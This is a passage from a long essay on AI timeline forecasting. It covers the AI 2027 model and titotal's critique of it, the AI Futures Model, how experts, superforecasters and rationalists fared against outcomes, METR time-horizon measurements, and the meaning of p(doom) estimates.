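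The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding errors and gave a full answer that December in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They traced the strange result for 2022 to a bug, and fixing it made the median date nine months later. Corrections prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own pushed it later still. With Lifland's inputs, the simpler version's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters called this sort of revision normal in a young field.

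They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. Their main argument was that a machine better than people at every task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so the curve must bend upwards at some point if such a machine is ever to arrive. They also argued that long tasks all draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system able to do a thousand-year task would need to learn little more to do a two-thousand-year one. They replied to the point about nanoseconds that anyone who assumes a much lower starting horizon should also assume a longer first doubling, since in their view doublings get easier as systems become more capable.

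Titotal had anticipated some of this and was not persuaded. Titotal argued that AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for programming tasks that take a day than for ones that take a year, so long tasks might get harder for them instead of easier.

The argument from infinite horizons is sound, but it doesn't establish when growth begins to accelerate. The authors accept that growth could stay close to a steady exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland set the rate of acceleration by comparing how hard various steps felt in his own experience of programming. Comparing steps of hours with steps of weeks gave a value close to the original 10%. Comparing steps of weeks with steps of years gave about 30%, which seemed too extreme to use. As the table above shows, the choice between steady and accelerating growth, which rests on intuition, changes the estimated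 date for Lifland's ten-year threshold by three years.

The two sides hardly disagreed about the six curves. The authors said they liked that part of the critique and that it would have fit well on their own blog.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, on December 31, 2025. It still uses METR's trend to estimate how capable an AI system must be to take over all of a company's programming, but it represents research in more detail. In the model, research requires people or AI systems to write code, computing power to run experiments, and "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results.

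Better AI systems write more of the code, so the company can set up experiments faster. The experiments make its software more efficient, which, together with new chips, produces better systems. Two things limit this feedback. Faster coding helps less and less once there aren't enough computers to run the experiments, and each further improvement takes more research than the last because the easier ideas have already been found.

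After AI systems have taken over the programming, the pace depends mainly on research taste. If taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling in the speed of research takes less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. Otherwise, progress slows until more computing power arrives. With median inputs and only taste improving, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter. The same model can therefore forecast either superintelligence within months of full automation or a long wait for more chips.

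With median inputs and accelerating growth, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. Its developers attribute about two of the five years to AI speeding up research less before programming is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, so doubling the speed of research would have doubled the rate of progress forever. They attribute one year each to counting the computing power that experiments use, expecting slower growth in chips and staff, and updating estimates of the time-horizon trend. They say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence from the world did, which means that much of the earlier date came from how they had built the model.

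Forecasters adjust the model's output using their own judgment. With Lifland's inputs, the model's estimate for the full automation of programming was late 2030, but he set his own median at mid-2032 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10% chance that it would happen by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or later.

Adding detail to the forecast did not make its date more stable. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates about a year and a half earlier in April 2026, because METR's horizon seemed to be doubling every four months instead of every 5.5 and the latest coding agents had impressed them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed its own more cautious estimates to the original model, moved its estimate from 2032 to 2031.

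### What a flawed model is good for

Titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on models like this, and should look for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, arguing that a precise date would only encourage overconfidence.

Lifland answers that people can't avoid acting on some view of the date. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, must weigh a large sacrifice now against benefits spread over a career. If she ignores AI because it is speculative, she is in effect assuming it is far away. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle her choice either, because it could mean spreading the probability evenly over a thousand years or taking seriously the short timelines of people who work at AI companies. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, adds that the critique was aimed at the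 few people who may be overreacting to AI, when most people are hardly reacting at all.

This is a good reason to think about dates, but it doesn't show that a simulation improves on an educated guess. The better defence of simulations is that they show which assumptions the date depends on. When Kokotajlo replaced accelerating growth with steady growth and kept his other inputs the same, his date for the automation of programming became five years later, 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, it moved to 2030. Two people who disagree about the date can run the same test to find out whether they disagree about the shape of the curve, the current pace or the threshold, and then look for evidence on that point. Cotra's report was useful in this way even though its date now looks wrong, because critics could find the faulty growth rate, replace it and see how much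 the date changed.

A simpler model can also show which details affect the estimated date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The simpler model leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, yet at current rates of growth it still gives late 2032 for the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development. This suggests that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on either of those developments. The result is only partly independent support for such a date, because both models assume that AI will take over more and more research work and that more research will keep producing better AI.

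The AI Futures Project has used its own model to find and work on a weakness, its heavy reliance on time horizons. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that this reliance made him nervous because he couldn't tell whether full automation required a horizon of one month or a hundred years. He would have preferred to extend a trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, but he lacked the data. In August 2026 the project added methods based on uplift and on revenue.

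A forecast based on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers, can be quite wrong about the threshold for full automation without changing the date much. Suppose that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the gain over working without it doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If full automation needs a thirtyfold speed-up instead, the wait is only about three months longer. The method does require a reliable measurement of how much AI is helping programmers and how quickly that help is growing.

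## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been, and whose were best?

Several groups have forecast the same AI results, and enough of the dates have now passed to compare them. Most people underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

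Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so this result suits him. He also chose the outcomes, most of which concern mathematics, programming and revenue. But other people's scores mostly support the same conclusion.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Since summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Researchers ask AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions, which call for probabilities and dates. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

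Some of the panel's forecasts proved too low almost at once. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the section's problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed.

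The size of that miss is somewhat uncertain. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, and the figures probably differ because the site changes its problems over time. The median expert's forecast was far too low on either figure.

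Todd joined the panel himself in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. Most other panellists predicted lower scores. The actual score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Panellists also underestimated how fast spending on AI would grow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters were about right on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and there has been none.

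Different groups' forecasts are often closer to each other than to the outcome. In April and May 2026, when the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the institute asked people to forecast the longest one any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

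By then the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2028 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. The institute also asked twice how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months the superforecasters' average answer rose by 0.39 points, about twice as much as the experts' did. They had started lower and ended close to the experts. This is roughly how people should revise their beliefs in light of evidence, although the superforecasters did it late.

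### A theorem 28 years early

AI researchers made the largest error. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd, who reports the figure, wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Problems in September and had since solved hundreds of other important open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium Problem, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

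The researchers could have given the event a 5% or 10% chance of happening within two years and still had a median of 2054, so their miss could have been bad luck. Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd himself gave 7% for December 2027. Anyone who makes many forecasts will see a few 7% events happen, so a single one proves little. But forecasts about FrontierMath, programming and time horizons missed in the same direction, which makes bad luck a poor explanation.

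Amateurs seem to have been less dismissive. On Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, which invited predictions for the coming year, 225 forecasters put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Problem at 40%. But their question, unlike the researchers', didn't ask for a date, so a forecaster could consistently believe that AI would probably solve the next problem and that it wouldn't do so until 2054.

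Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who expected such results soon. When he said so in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Company leaders have a worse record on other subjects. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that its editors had settled by September 2026, and only one had come true. The misses include predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code, by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

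That record conflicts less with Todd's kinder verdict than it seems to. The ledger's editors grade each prediction as a hit or a miss at its deadline, so one that comes true eight months late counts the same as one that never does, while Todd asked how late the predictions were. The editors also look for the loudest predictions, which are probably not the most careful ones. Someone budgeting for next year needs the deadline to be right, but someone guessing the state of AI in 2030 would not have been far wrong to believe the company leaders.

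### A survey of worried insiders

None of these groups represents the rationalist community. The nearest thing to a scored test of its forecasters is a survey run around the start of 2025 by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, above 10%. These opinions are common among people who work on AI safety, many of whom are rationalists or read rationalist writing.

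| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; 1 = expert solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
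| Americans naming technology as the main national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast did well on the technical tests. It was nearly exact on two, too low on two and too high on one. The survey also covered the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median forecaster correctly expected the company to raise its ratings for hacking and for acting independently, but gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

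The AI Digest group, which worried most about AI, was much more accurate than the expert panel in forecasting FrontierMath scores. Its median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Months later, with more evidence, most of the expert panel expected less than 32% for the end of 2026.

But about two-thirds of the ranked forecasters had the benefit of answering after OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath when the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast made before that announcement was so low that o3 had beaten it before 2025 began. Early forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, just as everyone else did.

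They also underestimated revenue by half, partly because the organisers gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Many forecasters seem to have multiplied that figure by two or three. Epoch AI calculated that doing the same with the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew almost fivefold. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, also guessed too low, at about $17 billion. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every technical test. She noted that this was the reverse of the usual complaint about AI forecasters, that they expect too much usefulness from machines that do well on tests.

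### AI 2027, graded and revised

Survey respondents give a single number once, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 makes predictions for every few months, and the team behind it has had to account for them in public.

For most of its first year, the AI 2027 scenario looked too fast. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR measured the model's 80% time horizon at 25 minutes. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, one reader pointed out that the accelerating line on the AI 2027 graph reached four hours by the end of the year, and took METR's result as strong evidence against that projection. Another noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 75%, while the scenario called for 85% by the end of the month.

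Others in the community were also revising towards slower progress. Rationalists have sometimes expected too much progress as well as too little. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for a leap that year, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, so there had been no leap, although the doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135.

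AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the group's own AI 2027 scenario, and finds that progress overall was about 65% as fast. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but OpenAI's valuation was well behind, reaching $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The group had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025. It now thought the speedup at the end of the year was about what it had originally believed it was at the beginning.

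The grade depends on which version of a prediction is used and how the results are averaged. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the predicted speed if one used a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the speed on the group's published graph, which contained an error. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging the predictions one by one gave 75%, and the median was 84%. The graders instead averaged by category, so that computing power would not dominate. They reported the resulting lower figure and gave the alternatives in a footnote.

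Many of the story's descriptions held up better than its numbers. It had coding agents that were useful but unreliable, and personal assistants that few people adopted. But it also had one American company leading the others by three to nine months, and its authors judged the real lead to be two months at most.

The pace then picked up, and by Todd's account events up to the autumn of 2026 had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, which made it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd adds that the scenario showed the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median, so they had always thought events were more likely to run late than early.

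The next revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to three times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to derive a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They had last updated their forecasts less than three months earlier. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

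The group moved its forecasts much earlier. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss its human researchers than give up its automated ones, would arrive before 2029. Now every forecaster in the group expected it during 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Several simple calculations supported an early date. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

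That last step probably moves the date too far. METR's figure is a rough estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the total acceleration from all causes were only 1.3 times. When a model makes a value very unlikely and an uncertain measurement then points to that value, Bayes' rule puts the best guess between the model's prediction and the measurement, because the measurement may be too high. Keeping only the runs that match the measurement ignores that possibility. The group knew that its model had failed in some way, called its analysis highly preliminary, and said it was publishing quickly because the matter was urgent.

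Since 2025 the group's dates have moved later, then earlier in April 2026, then earlier again. Changes of direction are not a fault in themselves, though critics sometimes treat the shifting dates as a sign that nobody in the group knows anything. A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because if she expects to move her date earlier, she should already have done so. The size of the last revision is more worrying. Forecasters whose ranges are wide enough should rarely see an outcome to which they gave less than 4%, and this group saw one within three months.

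### What caused the acceleration?

The new dates also depend on why Anthropic sped up. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered another explanation in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Epoch AI's index of model ability, which combines many tests into one scale, began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason step by step. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

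OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of improvement have each doubled once. If AI were now speeding up research on top of the earlier change, one might expect the leading edge to be improving four times as fast as it did before 2024. Nostalgebraist therefore suggested that Anthropic's doubling might be the same change that OpenAI had gone through earlier. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much.

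The next year of scores from Anthropic and OpenAI should help tell the two explanations apart, because a new training method would give a faster but steady pace, whereas the effect of AI speeding up research should compound. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but Anthropic redacted the parts METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the 80% figure.

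### Are the tests measuring the right thing?

Most of these scores come from tests whose answers a computer can check. A forecaster could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about how useful AI is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons implied by the same models' general test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 110 times too high for both. For the best model available in September, Naam's reconstruction gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

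Naam also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon had lengthened much more slowly between June and October than in either projection. He grants that many of the forecasters' predictions have been remarkably accurate, and he does not accuse them of bad faith. But he argues that they built their models before real data existed and should now change them.

No plausible error in METR's own measurements could account for a gap that size. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong contributor, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. We can therefore be fairly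 confident about the speed of progress on METR's kind of task, but not about the length of the horizon.

The better explanation is that the tasks differ. METR's latest results, from 20 November 2026, support Naam. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI kept improving exponentially on some abilities but was weaker wherever success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

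Naam answers three objections in his essay. One is that the index he used to project the horizons may not be the right measure. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and he has little data from Anthropic. The third is that some tasks are impossible, which could matter a great deal at a threshold of 80%. If 15% of the jobs employees give an AI system can't be done, because the instructions are wrong or the idea doesn't work, the system has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If a quarter are impossible, it can't reach 80%, however capable it is. METR's tests contain few such jobs, so part of the gap may come from impossible requests.

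The forecasters had also expected some gap between test and real-world horizons. Lifland's original ten-year threshold for a superhuman coder, about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, was meant to allow for it. Naam's ratios therefore weaken Lifland's forecast much less than one that treats the test horizon as the real one. Real-world horizons may be growing more slowly than test horizons, though four months of data from one company is limited evidence. If they are, Lifland's dates are also too early, because he assumed that progress on the tests would carry over at a fixed discount.

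### A weekend's work in 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation began with *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote alone over a weekend in 2021 and which described the following five years one at a time. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews its claims. Before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while they work, then agents and teams of agents. He expected companies to earn enough by 2023 to recoup training runs costing more than $100 million. His estimate of the computing power of the largest training run in 2024 was about right, and he called 2026 the age of the AI assistant.

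Kokotajlo's political predictions were much less accurate. He predicted a great surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that would change people's political opinions, and an internet divided into ideological territories, including a Christian one. He has since said that there was less propaganda than he had feared, and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion. Cleo Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical predictions are roughly on track, but China has not brought its AI companies and their computers under central control, which happens by mid-2026 in the story.

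This unevenness suggests that careful thinking about probabilities did not produce the accurate forecasts. If it had, it should also have helped at least somewhat with politics, the subject on which the Good Judgment Project tested its training. Nardo's simpler explanation is that Kokotajlo and others like him did well by drawing straight lines on logarithmic graphs and believing them "even if they sound sci-fi". Nobody has such a graph for how voters will react to AI or whether two governments will sign an agreement.

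### Did the method cause the successes?

The superforecasters' record is the main reason to doubt that rationalist training produces good AI forecasts. Their skills are by far the best tested in the field, and many of them have taken the best-tested course. Yet they underestimated AI more than the experts did in the 2022 existential risk tournament, and they tied with the public for last place in Todd's more recent comparison. They have had successes, such as expecting AI to match their own forecasting sooner than the experts or the public did, and in 2026 they became more optimistic than the experts about time horizons. But their habits of starting from base rates and expecting little change, which help them forecast world politics, made their AI forecasts less accurate.

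Whether forecasters extended trends explains more of the difference in their accuracy. Epoch AI thought that people in the AI Digest survey had underestimated progress on Cybench partly because they considered how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend. Todd found a similar mistake in his own forecasts. When a score is growing exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. In late 2025 he corrected this and another error, and his forecasts then improved.

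But a forecaster still has to choose a trend. The record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the expert panel answered in April 2026. If it doubled every seven months, the long-run average, it would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is exactly the experts' median, though they may not have reasoned this way. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of six. Todd's other error was to forecast halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, because nobody could tell in early 2025 which would last. A forecaster who chose the faster trend may have had good judgement or good luck, and it is hard to tell which from one or two years of results.

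That judgement might come from following the field closely. Professional expertise alone can't explain it, since the researchers who said 2054 are as expert as anyone, and the AI Digest forecasters were rather junior. Of the 73% who claimed some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. A worried amateur may follow the latest models' scores more closely than a researcher who has spent a career on one method. The superforecasters' rapid revision also fits, because by 2026 anybody who read the news was paying attention to AI. The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured how closely each group follows the field.

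Rationalists may have forecast well because they expected fast progress and then lived through a period of it. The AI Digest survey offers a partial test, because some respondents expected human-level machines by 2030 and others later. The first group made bolder predictions on technical tests, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's slightly better score could easily be chance. Prior belief therefore doesn't explain who did well within the survey. It may still explain why respondents did well as a whole, since nearly all of them expected such machines by 2040 and there were few real sceptics to compare them with.

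Of the AI Futures Project staff who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 forecasters, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Kokotajlo had answered before o3, and came eighth among the 138 people who did so. The three gained most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, but they also gained on public concern about AI, which rose more slowly than the median forecast. Someone who simply predicted more of everything would not have done well on that question. Their worst answers were on SWE-bench and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

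This also counts against the suspicion that people remember only the accurate forecasts, because the survey fixed its questions and recorded the answers in advance. Anyone can find a brilliant old blog post by searching through thousands, and Yudkowsky's forecast of a 90% chance of AI between 2005 and 2025 gets less attention than Kokotajlo's essay. If three people were drawn at random, the chance that all of them would finish in the top tenth is about one in a thousand. If the three always agreed, it would be one in ten. Colleagues who discuss AI every day tend to be right or wrong together, so their ranks are closer to one good result than to three.

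Even an honest assessment of a forecast can depend on when it is made. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, written in June 2026, examines a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI within a few years. The scorecard did not count the essay's forecast of about $100 billion in annualized revenue as a success, because estimates that spring were at most $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion.

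Rationalists often cite their early warnings about Covid-19 as proof that their methods work outside AI. In *Seeing the Smoke*, which he posted on LessWrong at the end of February 2020, Jacob Falkovich urged readers to prepare while most Western governments were still telling people to carry on as usual. A week earlier, according to Alexander's *A Failure, but Not of Prediction* (April 2020), Good Judgment's superforecasters had put the chance of more than 200,000 confirmed cases by 20 March at only 3%, but the total did exceed 200,000 by that date.

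Belief in fast AI progress can't explain that difference, and few of the people giving the warnings were epidemiologists. A willingness to extend trends would explain it well. When the superforecasters answered, the world had about 76,000 confirmed cases, mostly in China, where the outbreak was slowing. Cases were rising steeply in a handful of other countries, but the numbers there were still tiny, so forecasters again had to decide which trend to extend. Rationalists had also been writing about pandemics as a threat to humanity for more than a decade, and may have been readier than others to take one seriously. Selective memory is harder to rule out here than in the AI surveys, because the warnings were mostly blog posts and private advice instead of recorded probabilities, and someone who stocked up on food for an epidemic that never came would have had little reason to write about it.

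## Do probabilities for one-off events mean anything?

People can grade forecasts of test scores and revenue once the date arrives, but they will never be able to grade most estimates of p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or something nearly as bad. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Scott Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three. The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes those figures in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), pointing out that they make extinction by AI more likely than Marco Rubio's winning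 the 2028 Republican nomination, based on prediction-market odds.

Pinker wanted the figures to look absurd, but he could make the comparison only because Alexander had given a number. If Alexander had called AI "a real danger", nobody could have told whether he thought it more or less likely than a Rubio nomination. A credence about a one-off event therefore has a meaning, because it commits its holder to comparisons and choices. Most of the dispute is about the separate question of whether anyone else should trust it.

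### What the betting argument proves

In the 1920s and 1930s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti independently linked degrees of belief, or credences, to bets. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if an event happens. Someone whose credence in the event is 30% should be willing to buy or sell the ticket for £30. If her credences break the laws of probability, a bookmaker who knows no more than she does can offer her a set of bets that together guarantee her a loss.

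If a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2035, a 40% chance of arriving between 2035 and 2060, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never, her probabilities add up to 110%. For each possibility, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket that pays £100 if it happens, charging £30, £40 and £40. She spends £110 and exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses £10 whatever happens. If her probabilities added up to 90%, he could instead buy the three tickets from her for £90 and collect £100.

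This shows that credences should be consistent, but consistent credences can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who is 98% sure of AGI before 2035 is as safe from the bookmaker as one who is 98% sure it will come after 2060 or never. The argument also assumes that a forecaster will buy or sell a ticket at the same price. Someone who would pay at most £10 for the first ticket, and sell it for at least £60, can turn down every price in between, so the bookmaker can't exploit her even though she has no single credence.

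Defenders of these probabilities reply that every choice, including doing nothing, is a bet. A government that leaves AI unregulated is acting as though the risk were too small to justify regulation. But this shows only that it puts the probability of harm below some threshold, which depends on how bad it considers each outcome.

Extinction is also awkward to bet on because no one could collect the winnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky found a way round this. Caplan paid $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would break even on average at a 50% chance of doom. However, someone who badly needed cash might accept the same terms without believing in doom, so the bet measures belief only roughly.

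### Words or numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". An official at the State Department asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official had supposed. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

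In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether numbers only add meaningless detail to forecasts, as a sceptic could argue. They rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into coarser categories that matched common verbal expressions, including some that intelligence agencies recommend to their analysts, and found that this consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

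A made-up example shows how much rounding can reduce a forecast's accuracy. A well-calibrated forecaster gives one event 60% and another 85%. Her editor changes both to "likely", which readers take to mean 72.5%. Each forecast is then off by 12.5 points, which worsens its expected Brier score by 0.125², or about 0.016. On the same scale, an hour of training improved the scores of Good Judgment Project volunteers who worked alone by about as much.

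But the tournament questions had answers that the forecasters could learn from. The experiment shows that people can make finer distinctions about elections and wars in the near future than everyday words allow. It doesn't show that the difference between an 8% and a 12% chance of extinction contains any information. People misunderstand numbers, too. Narayanan and Kapoor (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024) recall that Lina Khan, then head of the American competition regulator, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought 15% was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

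Holden Karnofsky makes a more modest case for numbers in *Bayesian Mindset*. He weighs the practical advantages and drawbacks of trying to base decisions entirely on probabilities and values, an ideal he calls unrealistic, and he doesn't claim that this is the correct theory of decision. In his example, a traveller can buy insurance for $10. She thinks there is a 1% chance that she will need it, in which case it will refund her $500 airfare. The insurance is worth 1% of $500, or $5, so she should not buy it.

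His case depends on whether the habit helps. A friend who thinks the traveller should buy the insurance now has to say whether she disagrees about the 1% or the $500, so they can discuss that specific disagreement. This helps even if the 1% is inaccurate. Still, the traveller could find out how often people claim on such policies, and nobody can do the same for extinction.

### No reference class, no theory, no track record

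Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known objection to using such estimates in policy. They accept that a unique event can in principle have a probability, but argue that the published figures for AI have no basis, so a government can't use them to justify restricting people's freedom.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparison classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

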